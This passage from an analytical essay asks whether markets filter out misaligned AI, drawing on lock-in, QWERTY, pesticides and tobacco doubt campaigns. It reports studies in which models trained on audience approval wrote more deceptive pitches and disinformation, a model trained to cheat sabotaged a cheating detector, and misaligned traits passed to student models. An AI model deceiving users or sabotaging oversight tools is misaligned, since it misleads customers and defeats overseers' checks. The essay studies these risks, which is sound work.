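1. A model receives the description of a real product from Amazon and writes two sales pitches, reasoning before each.
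2. Twenty simulated customers read both pitches, comment on them and choose one. Another model, GPT-4o mini, plays all the customers, using a different life story for each.
3. The experimenters keep the pitch that most customers chose, and discard the other.
4. They train the first model to produce the winning pitch and the reasoning that led to it. In a second version of the method, they also train it to predict the customers' comments.
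5. The trained model competes against its untrained self on new products, while GPT-4o checks the pitches of both for misrepresentation.

El and Zou did the same with election messages based on real candidates' biographies and social media posts based on news articles. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and told both to stay truthful. The table gives the percentage of messages in which the checker found each kind of bad behaviour. Where there are two figures, the first is for training on choices alone and the second is for training on choices and comments.

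| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.4 / 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 / 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 / 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 / 6.4 |
| Elections: populism | 26.7 | 30.0 / 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 / 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 / 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 / 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.7 / 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 / 1.4 |

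The bad behaviour became more common after training in nine of the ten comparisons, which covered two models and five kinds of behaviour. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by 15 to 29 percent even as its posts became more popular. The rates were low both before and after training, except for populism, which many people would not count as misalignment.

The two figures in the best-known result, a 6.3 percent increase in sales and a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, come from different training runs. Llama trained on choices alone won 56.3 percent of its contests against the untrained version, 6.3 points above an even split, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent. When Llama was also trained on comments, its win rate was 5.9 points above an even split, and its misrepresentation rose by 14.0 percent.

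That 14.0 percent increase is a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. It is within the checker's margin of error. El and Zou ran the checker three times on each set of pitches. The trained and untrained models had identical scores in two of those runs, so the whole increase comes from the other run.

The headline result for elections also combines figures from different runs. The 4.9-point gain in votes comes from Llama, while the 22.3 percent rise in disinformation and the 12.5 percent rise in populism come from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in that run. The social media figures all come from one run and are the most convincing. Qwen gained 7.5 points while its disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts, and the checker gave similar results each of the three times it was run.

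El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second simulated audience, described by demographic facts such as age and income instead of life stories. On average, misrepresentation still rose by 18 percent and populism by 19 percent, while disinformation in elections did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training on an audience's approval can evidently increase dishonesty, but the size of the increase depends on the audience.

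They also tested some of the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. This is too large a difference to be luck. But it does not show that people preferred to be deceived, because misleading pitches were too rare to explain it. Suppose each of them won every time, when an honest pitch would have won half the time. They would have added only

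0.026 × 0.5 = 0.013

or 1.3 of the 6.2 points. Most of the advantage must have come from something harmless, such as livelier writing.

These readers also never received the product. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. A customer who bought the case and found it was something else could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can penalise fabrications in ways their simulated users could not, which might reduce the misalignment.

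But the buyer of a sales model is the shop, not the person reading the pitch. A shop that compared models by sales would pick the trained Llama, and would probably not notice three more misleading pitches per thousand. The filtering argument then depends on whether customers complain enough to make the shop care.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Buyers have better information about how often a model bluffs. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know:

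guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

Leading models differed widely in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also ranks models by general ability, and the table shows both measures.

| | Guessing rate | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 59 |
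| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 50 |

A model with a low rate is not necessarily useful. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the firm's listing, at 1 percent, and a model that refused every question would score zero. A wrong answer is also not always a sign of misalignment, since a model may be overconfident without being deceptive. But whatever the cause, users who ask a factual question don't want a guess presented as a fact.

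Developers can evidently reduce guessing. In September Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the improvement had not made it less accurate. This is what the filtering argument would predict once someone publishes a measure of a fault, although OpenAI may have had other reasons. (The later figure of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra does not necessarily mean that the problem got worse, because the firm changed its questions in October.)

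Sales do not obviously track guessing rates. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a 92 percent guessing rate, was one of OpenAI's main models for much of the third quarter of 2026, when the company's revenue was growing fast. Total revenue is only weak evidence of what customers care about, but a developer can evidently grow very fast while selling a model that almost always guesses instead of declining to answer.

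GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon now offer a better test. They are nearly equal in general ability, but Astra guesses about five times as often as Carbon. If customers value models that admit when they don't know, Carbon should gain on Astra over the coming months, especially among those who use AI to look up facts. Both models are too new for sales figures to show whether this is happening.

Many buyers may never look at the guessing rate. In the firm's overall index, Artificial Analysis gives not guessing a weight of just 5 percent. If the index counts the share of unknown questions on which a model doesn't guess, Carbon's 48-point advantage over Astra adds only

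0.05 × 48 = 2.4

points to its overall score. A buyer who goes by the headline ranking is therefore choosing almost entirely on ability.

### What would reliability be worth to a business?

Businesses have a stronger reason than casual users to pay for a model that declines to answer when it lacks the answer, because they bear the losses from acting on a wrong one. Suppose one model can answer 65 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the rest, while another can answer only 55 but guesses on 4 percent of the rest.

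| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold model | 65 | 21 | 14 |
| Cautious model | 55 | 2 | 43 |

If a right answer is worth v and a wrong one costs c, the cautious model is the better buy when

55v − 2c > 65v − 21c

which is true when c is more than about half of v. Someone settling an argument in a pub loses little from a wrong answer and should choose the bold model. A pharmacist checking a dose should choose the cautious one, and should be willing to pay considerably more for it. On this reasoning the market would divide, with reliable models selling to professionals and bold ones to everybody else.

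The division depends on customers knowing how much errors cost them, which is hard to judge from daily use. The cautious model declines to answer 43 of every 100 questions, and the user notices every time. The bold model declines only 14, but its 21 wrong answers look like its right ones until somebody checks them. An employee who tried both for an afternoon could easily recommend the wrong one. A company would do better to test both on questions whose answers it already knows.

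## Can buyers get locked in to a misaligned AI system?

A company may keep its current AI model even after its own tests show that another is better, because switching would cost too much. This lock-in is a problem for the argument that markets filter out misaligned systems, even when buyers know about a fault and dislike it.

### How chance can choose the winner

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed that a market can become locked in to a technology by accident. He modelled customers who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

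Suppose the technologies are two AI assistants, A and B. Half of all customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A customer values the preferred assistant at 10 and the other at 8. Each assistant also gains 1 for every person already using it, perhaps because more users mean more add-ons and more advice. Nobody switches after choosing. Someone who naturally prefers B will then choose A if

8 + a > 10 + b

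where a and b are the numbers of people already using A and B. Once A is three users ahead, everybody chooses it.

Now take six customers, three of each kind. If the three who prefer A happen to arrive first, A wins them, then the other three, and then everyone who comes later. If the three who prefer B arrive first, B wins the whole market. The products and the people are the same in both cases. When customers arrive in random order, an early lead of x users gives A a chance of

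(x + 3) / 6

of taking the market, so being one user ahead is enough to make its chance 67 percent.

Suppose A has ten users and B has none when someone discovers a fault that makes A worth 5 less to everyone. A is still worth 15 to the people who naturally prefer it and 13 to the rest, while B is worth 8 to the first group and 10 to the second. New customers will keep choosing A despite knowing about the fault, although all of them would be better off if B had the ten users.

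How quickly a market locks in depends a good deal on how much customers gain from others using the same product. In Arthur's own example, reproduced in *Path Dependence* by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, each user adds only 0.1 to the product's value. A technology then needs a lead of 21 users to lock in the market, which takes 441 customers on average instead of nine.

Arthur also described a case in which everyone ends up with the worse product. Product A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while product B starts at 4 and gains 3. Each customer in turn chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if customers had adopted it instead. Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, objected that a company that owned B could foresee this, sell B below cost at first and make a profit later. AI developers have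 been willing to lose money while they attract customers. But this tactic favours the developer that can afford the largest losses, which may not have the best-aligned product.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes developed the layout by trial and error around 1870 to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming. Later typewriters avoided jamming in other ways, and some put the most common letters in the row that was easiest to reach. David (1985) asked in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* why QWERTY won anyway.

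David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was taught for QWERTY machines. Employers bought the machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout they expected to find at work. Because rearranging the letters on a machine was cheaper than retraining typists, manufacturers switched to QWERTY. David thought the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days.

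*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. Their 1996 article in Reason, *Typing Errors*, describes the flaws in a Navy report that compared the two. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout for 83 hours went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY gained only 28 percent. But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak was the Navy's top expert on such studies, and one researcher says that he ran this one.

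Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most, while Puffert reports an expert's estimate of about 10 percent. If the advantage is 5 percent and retraining takes 83 hours, someone who types four hours a day would save about 11 minutes a day and need nearly two years to recover the retraining time. Puffert accepts that switching would not be worthwhile. He also thinks that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about typing schools, so chance may still have decided which layout became standard. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, doubts that chance decided it and describes QWERTY as a highly efficient response to the needs and technical problems of its time.

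QWERTY is therefore weak evidence that markets hold on to very bad products. It is better evidence that they hold on to slightly bad ones. A buyer will put up with a fault if

f × T < S

where f is what the fault costs the buyer each year, T is the number of years the buyer expects to go on using the product, and S is the cost of switching. Harm to outsiders doesn't count towards f.

### Pesticides

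Chemical pesticides harm third parties, and farmers have found them hard to give up. In *Sprayed to Death*, Cowan and Gunby (1996) tried to explain why most farmers still relied on chemicals although many experts preferred integrated pest management. That approach uses insects that eat pests and minimizes spraying.

According to Puffert's summary, integrated pest management may not work on one farm alone, because chemicals drift over from neighbouring fields and kill the helpful insects. Suppose a farmer earns $100 an acre by spraying. Integrated pest management would earn $120 if all the neighbours used it too, but only $60 if they kept spraying. No farmer will change alone, though each would gain $20 an acre if they all changed together. A joint change is harder to arrange when more farms have to agree. Farmers also learn from experience with whatever method is already common in their area.

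In 1946, a year after DDT went on general sale in the United States, government biologists reported that it killed birds and fish. Houseflies in Sweden were already becoming resistant to it. Many farmers responded to resistance by spraying more, which killed more of the insects that had kept pests down. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* brought the danger to wide attention in 1962, and the United States banned nearly all uses of DDT ten years later.

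However, farmers mostly replaced DDT with other chemicals. Some of the substitutes, such as parathion, broke down faster but were far more poisonous to the people spraying them. The National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* (1996) still warned about resistant pests and outbreaks that pesticides had caused. An international assessment on the website Weltagrarbericht calls chemicals the cornerstone of pest control in many parts of the world. Its reasons include the chemicals' immediate results and the equipment and skills that farmers have built up.

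| | DDT in farming | Reliance on chemical pesticides |
|---|---|---|
| First credible evidence of harm | 1946 | 1946 |
| General recognition | 1962 | 1960s |
| End of general use | 1972 in the United States; 2004 under a global treaty | Continues |
| Who ended it | Governments | Nobody yet |
| Persistence | 26 to 58 years | 80 years so far |

Farmers who gave up chemical pesticides often had little choice. Around 1970, growers in north-eastern Mexico abandoned hundreds of thousands of acres of cotton because no available chemical could still kill the tobacco budworm. Puffert likewise notes that resistance and new pests have sometimes ended the lock-in. Buyers can more easily escape a fault that eventually ruins the product for them than one that only harms other people.

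### Leaving an AI model

A single AI model is much easier to leave than a keyboard layout or a pesticide. People give it instructions in ordinary language, so anyone who can use one chatbot can use another, whatever their neighbours use. Many developers accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so a programmer can sometimes change models by editing one line of code. An AI model may benefit from having many users, but the benefit probably levels off. Arthur (1983) noted in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of his economic model, that competing technologies can share a market if such benefits level off.

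Individuals can switch AI systems within days, while large organisations may need months. In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on military uses. The order, which Anthropic challenged in court, gave the Defense Department six months to replace them. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, quickly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, partly because some ChatGPT users sided with the company.

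Companies that build products on language models tend to stay with their supplier. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed such companies in 2025. Only 11 percent had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23 percent had changed nothing. Another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed 100 technology executives that year and found that AI agents were making it harder to switch. Some companies had written pages of instructions for one particular model and would have to test everything again with another. But 37 percent of the executives said their companies were using five or more models.

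Despite this loyalty, the market changed quickly. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. Spending was growing so fast that new customers and new projects mattered more than old ones. In Arthur's model, a lead is decisive only if new customers care what earlier customers chose, and here they don't seem to have cared much.

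Contracts can delay a switch, since large customers often commit for a year or more. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, lets customers leave a cloud service with two months' notice and will ban switching charges from January 2027. It should cover many AI services sold through the cloud.

Rapidly falling prices can encourage a customer to switch or to wait. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test had fallen more than 280-fold in about two years. Suppose a company pays $25,000 a month, a rival offers an equally good model for $15,000, and switching would cost $100,000. The company would recover that cost in ten months. But if it expects its present supplier to match the price in six months, switching would save only $60,000, so it should stay. The same reasoning applies to a fault that the supplier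 has promised to fix. Many of the companies that upgraded with the same supplier may therefore have chosen to wait for improvements rather than been locked in.

In any case, the developer usually retires the model before long:

| | Release | Retirement | Time on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, for software developers | February 2025 | July 2025 | Under 5 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
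| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |

When a developer retires a model, it also becomes easier for customers to switch to a competitor, because they have to test a replacement anyway. Even GPT-4o's most devoted users could not keep it in ChatGPT. Models that anyone can download are an exception, since their developers cannot recall the copies.

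Any one commercial model is therefore unlikely to last as long as leaded gasoline did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose shortcuts annoyed programmers, was on sale for only a year. But later models from Anthropic and its rivals still took shortcuts, just as farmers who gave up DDT switched to other pesticides.

### How a fault could outlive a model

If each model has a chance p of passing a fault on to the next, the fault will last for an average of

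1 / (1 − p)

generations. That is two generations if p is 50 percent, but 20 if p is 95 percent.

One reason to expect inheritance is that developers reuse expensive work. They first train a base model on a vast amount of text, and then use further training to shape its behaviour. Several products can share one base. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, built its R1 model on the base it had made for an earlier model, V3. Many smaller companies adapt bases that larger ones have published. If a fault begins in the base, all of these products may have it unless later training removes it. Developers also reuse training data, automated graders and tests. These parts have to work together, much as typewriters and typists did, so replacing one of them can mean changing the rest. (Competing models from different developers also tend to make similar errors.)

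Models can also learn faults from each other's writing. In a common technique called distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. If a teacher flatters people, a student trained on its answers will probably flatter them too. The developer can at least look for flattery in the examples and delete it.

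AI systems write much of the code that developers use to train and test new models. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks where cheating worked. When they asked it to help build a tool to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 percent of the time. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so ordinary models presumably attempt such sabotage much less often. But a weak test lets a fault pass to the next model even if the weakness is accidental.

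### Subliminal learning

A student model may inherit a fault from its teacher even if every visible trace of the fault is deleted from the training examples. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning.

In their best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a small version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. This student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and they removed any reasoning that was wrong or looked misaligned.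 Students trained on what remained still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of normal teachers.

The transfer worked only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Animal preferences also transferred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but according to an OpenAI developer, both started from the same parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

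Some algebra helps to explain this. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how small changes in parameters affect the model's output on the number sequences. In the simplest case, a student that starts from the same parameters and learns to match the teacher's output will first change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the training step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

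Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst does not move away, whatever the data are about. A student that starts from different parameters has a different J, so the argument no longer holds.

Later research at first made subliminal learning look like a narrow danger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced it to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Telling a teacher model to love cats shifts its activity in that direction, and training a student model on numbers the teacher generates shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. But shifting a model called OLMo in its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting numbers that another model, Qwen, had produced with the same trait.

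Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the trait usually disappeared when they changed the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, for example by telling the student model it was ChatGPT instead of Qwen. The trait appeared only when they used LoRA, a method that uses less computing power because it trains a small add-on, and not when they retrained the whole model.

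The most recent results are less reassuring. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that preferences could pass between models with different starting parameters, training text, sizes and designs. They used two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo, and also got the effect while retraining a whole model. The table gives their results for training on numbers, where a student counts as successful if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did.

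| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median rise in probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

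Transfer evidently doesn't require a shared base model, but sharing one makes the effect much larger when students learn from numbers. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after the student had trained so much that it had become worse at ordinary language.

The advantage of a shared base was less clear when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a method developers increasingly use. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is easier to explain than learning from numbers, because the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear". When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training signal in one version of the experiment, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

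Nearly all of this later work is about harmless preferences in small models, so it is hard to say how much misalignment would pass between commercial models. The risk is probably greatest when a developer trains a new release on the outputs of an older one built on the same base model. Switching to a new base model should weaken the effect but might not remove every inherited trait. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering.

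### Depending on AI in general

People could also become locked in to AI as a whole. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system deliberately seizing power. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, these institutions will have less reason to look after people. Similarly, governments that rely on oil revenue can give less attention to their citizens.

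Kulveit and colleagues think competition would make it hard to keep people in charge, because a company or country that did so could fall behind rivals that didn't. They also expect the problem to spread to politics, because companies that earned their money from AI could use that money to influence governments, which would then be less likely to restrain them.

If they are right, the filtering argument will weaken over time. Markets respond to what buyers can pay, and people whose work is no longer worth much might have little to spend. An AI system could then serve its paying customers well while neglecting most of humanity.

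One objection is that this describes dependence on AI, not on misaligned AI. Countries that depended on gasoline still removed the lead from it. YouTube once recommended videos mainly by clicks, but later took account of how long people watched and what they said they liked. Dependence on AI likewise need not do lasting harm as long as people can find and repair its faults. Some critics conclude that the real danger is AI that seeks power and resists repair, and that dependence alone would be much less serious.

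The objection assumes that the people who suffer from a fault can get someone to repair it. Subpostmasters noticed Horizon's errors early but could do little about them, because the Post Office controlled the software and did not have to listen. Kulveit and colleagues worry that most people could end up in a similar position. That would happen only if the companies and governments in charge of AI lost interest in repairing it or became unable to. Dependence might make this more likely, but would not be enough by itself.

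Lock-in also depends on whether a fault can be separated from what makes the product useful. Refiners could remove lead and still sell gasoline, but spraying the same pests year after year naturally leads to pesticide resistance. Known faults in AI may be more like lead, since Chen and colleagues' agents reduced ten of them in small models at little cost. Hidden shortcuts may be more like resistance, because they can come from the same training that makes a model useful.

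## Can companies keep a harmful product on sale by creating doubt?

Lock-in can keep customers using a product they know is faulty. A seller can also keep customers by creating doubt about the evidence of harm. American cigarette companies did this for nearly half a century, and their internal documents show how.

### The evidence against cigarettes

In 1900 lung cancer was so rare that doctors had published only about 140 cases, according to Proctor's *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link*. As the disease became more common, some doctors suspected smoking, while others blamed road tar, air pollution or poison gas from the First World War. In 1939 Franz Hermann Müller, of Cologne Hospital, compared 86 lung cancer patients with a similar number of people without cancer, and found that the patients were much more likely to have smoked. Five more such studies appeared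 in 1950.

Patients might have misremembered how much they smoked, so researchers next followed healthy people to see who fell ill. The American Cancer Society tracked 180,000 older men and announced in June 1954 that heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar non-smokers. Experimenters also found that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours when painted on mice, and chemists found known carcinogens in the smoke.

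The companies' own scientists could see this too. Claude Teague, a chemist at RJ Reynolds, reviewed the research for his managers in 1953 and concluded that it tended to confirm the link. That summer the American Tobacco Company paid for secret animal tests to find out whether the tobacco or the cigarette paper was to blame, and learned that it was the tobacco.

### The Plaza Hotel and the "Frank Statement"

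After newspapers and magazines covered the mouse experiments, tobacco shares fell sharply. In mid-December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. (Proctor dates the meeting to the 14th, and PBS's *A Council of War* to the 15th.) They turned to Hill & Knowlton, the country's most influential public relations firm. Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* recounts that the firm's founder, John Hill, had quit smoking for his health about ten years earlier. Hill thought people would distrust advertisements about safety because the companies had an obvious interest. People trusted science, so he advised the companies to get involved in it, and his staff began looking for researchers who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer.

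In January 1954, tobacco companies ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. They told readers there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research into the question. In 1970, Philip Morris's director of research wrote that the industry wanted "evidence which we believe denies the allegation". The committee that handed out the research money funded a good deal of work that had little to do with smoking. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists it supported said their research helped to explain how smoking affects health.

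Other industries used this approach before cigarette companies did. The lead industry bought influence over research in the 1920s, and sugar producers set up a foundation in 1943 to fund studies that supported their position. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that the sugar foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, moved to the tobacco committee in 1954.

The companies also took advantage of a real disagreement about method. Nobody could ethically assign people at random to smoke for thirty years, so the case against smoking rested largely on comparisons between people who had chosen to smoke and people who had not. Some scientists thought such comparisons could not prove cause and effect, and the industry repeated their objection for decades. In a 1966 government survey, more than 60 percent of smokers agreed that the link was "not yet proved" because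 it was "only based on statistics".

### The slow decline of smoking

In 1962 the US surgeon general, Luther Terry, set up a committee of ten scientists to settle whether smoking harms health. He excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking and let the tobacco industry strike names from the list of candidates. The committee concluded in January 1964 that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. According to the US Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), the public was slow to accept this.

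The table's polling figures come from that history. Its smoking rates come from the American Lung Association's *Adult Smoking Rate Trends By Sex, Race, and Age*, except the 2025 rate, which comes from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026).

| | American adults who smoked | Americans who said smoking causes lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | No figure | 41% |
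| 1965 | 42.4% | No figure |
| 1970 | 37.4% | About 70% (1970s) |
| 1980 | 33.2% | About 80% (1980s) |
| 1990 | 25.5% | About 90% (1990s) |
| 2010 | 19.3% | No figure |
| 2025 | 9.1% | No figure |

Cigarette consumption peaked in the early 1960s at about 4,400 a year per adult, or 12 a day, and had fallen to about 1,200 a year by 2012. Fortune (2026) attributes the decline in smoking to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, public education and changing social attitudes. Buyers did change their minds, but governments and campaigners spent decades persuading them and made smoking more expensive and less convenient.

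Congress's first response was weak. A 1965 law put a label on each pack warning that smoking "may be hazardous", which was much less definite than the committee's conclusion. The same law barred the Federal Trade Commission for four years from placing new controls on cigarette advertising. Observers at the time thought the industry had accepted the label in return for this protection.

The federal government sued the tobacco companies for fraud in 1999. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* lists five things they deceived the public about: the harm to smokers, addiction, "light" cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine, and second-hand smoke. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections and to stop using words such as "light"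 and "mild", as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported. But an appeals court had already ruled that she could not make them give up their past profits. It later upheld her findings only in part, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*, and the corrections did not appear on television until November 2017.

| | Cigarettes in the United States |
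|---|---|
| First credible evidence of harm | 1950 (perhaps 1939) |
| General recognition | 1964 (government); 1970s (most of the public) |
| End of general use | Continues, though sales have fallen since 1982 |
| Who reduced it | Governments, courts, campaigners and smokers who quit |
| Persistence | 76 years so far |

### How much was doubt and how much was addiction?

Cigarettes might have lasted this long without any deception, because nicotine is addictive. In 1953 a research director at one tobacco company said it was fortunate "for us" that smoking was "a habit they can't break". VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues found in *Adult Smoking Cessation* that most of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. About half tried, and fewer than one in ten succeeded.

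A rough calculation shows how much of the delay addiction might explain. Suppose that 10 percent of smokers quit each year and that nobody takes up the habit. Starting from the 1965 rate, the share of adults still smoking 20 years later would be

42.4 × 0.9^20 ≈ 5 percent

The true figure for 1985 was 30.1 percent. Quitting was probably harder before nicotine patches and smoking bans, so addiction may explain more of the gap than this suggests. But it cannot explain why so many people started smoking after the evidence of harm was established. Advertising and social custom encouraged them, and so did the belief that scientists were still undecided.

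The best evidence that doubt mattered comes from doctors. They were as vulnerable to nicotine as anyone else, but they understood the research sooner. The share who smoked fell from 60 percent in 1949 to 30 percent in 1964, before most of the public had begun to quit. The exact timing is uncertain, because a 1960 poll that Proctor cites found that 43 percent of doctors smoked regularly. Only a third of the doctors polled called smoking a major cause of lung cancer.

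The industry also measured the effect of its own propaganda. In 1973 its lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, tested a film it was showing around the country, including to high school students. The share of viewers who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer fell from 74.9 percent before the screening to 57.1 percent afterwards. That is a large effect for one film, though some viewers may have changed their minds again within a week.

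Corrections also worked while broadcasters were required to air them. From 1967, American broadcasters had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages to balance cigarette advertisements, and annual consumption per adult fell from 4,197 cigarettes in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. Congress then banned cigarette advertisements from the air, so broadcasters no longer had to run the anti-smoking messages, and consumption rose again for a while.

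Meanwhile, competition pushed the companies towards products that seemed safer. Another research director said in 1953 how wonderful it would be to produce the first "cancer-free cigarette", because of what his company could then do to its competitors. The filtering argument relies on this incentive. But smokers could not measure their own risk of cancer, so companies could win them over with filters and "light" brands. Judge Kessler found that these products had no significant health benefit, and many smokers drew harder on them.

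AI systems contain nothing like nicotine, so doubt alone would probably not keep customers for as long as tobacco companies kept smokers. Flattering chatbots may come closest to nicotine, since some users strongly resisted losing GPT-4o.

### The method, step by step

Wendell Potter, a former health insurance executive whom *Social Studies of Science and denialism* quotes, described tobacco as two industries, one that makes cigarettes and one that works full-time "to foster doubt". The second one's method had roughly six steps:

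1. Agree on a common position with competitors.
2. Pay for research and control what scientists study and publish.
3. Find scientists who doubt the harm and give them publicity.
4. Demand a standard of proof that the evidence cannot meet.
5. Keep damaging findings private.
6. Win over politicians and the press, and offer voluntary measures in place of binding rules.

AI companies have plenty of influence over research. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares large technology companies with Big Tobacco, examined computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from such companies. Developers also employ many of the people who study misalignment and decide how much access outsiders get to their models. However, the tobacco committee mostly paid for research that avoided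 the main question, while AI developers publish much research on how their own products misbehave. A closer parallel would be tobacco companies' control over publication. According to the European Environment Agency, the industry's lawyers and executives, rather than scientists, controlled its research on risk.

AI companies have reportedly discouraged unwelcome findings on several occasions. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, one of the leaders of its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove her name from it, and she lost her job in the dispute that followed. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that an economist had left after warning colleagues that his team was turning into an advocacy group. OpenAI denied this. Court filings released in November 2025 alleged that Meta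 had dropped a study in which people felt less depressed and lonely after a week without Facebook. One employee had compared keeping quiet about such results to what tobacco companies did. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

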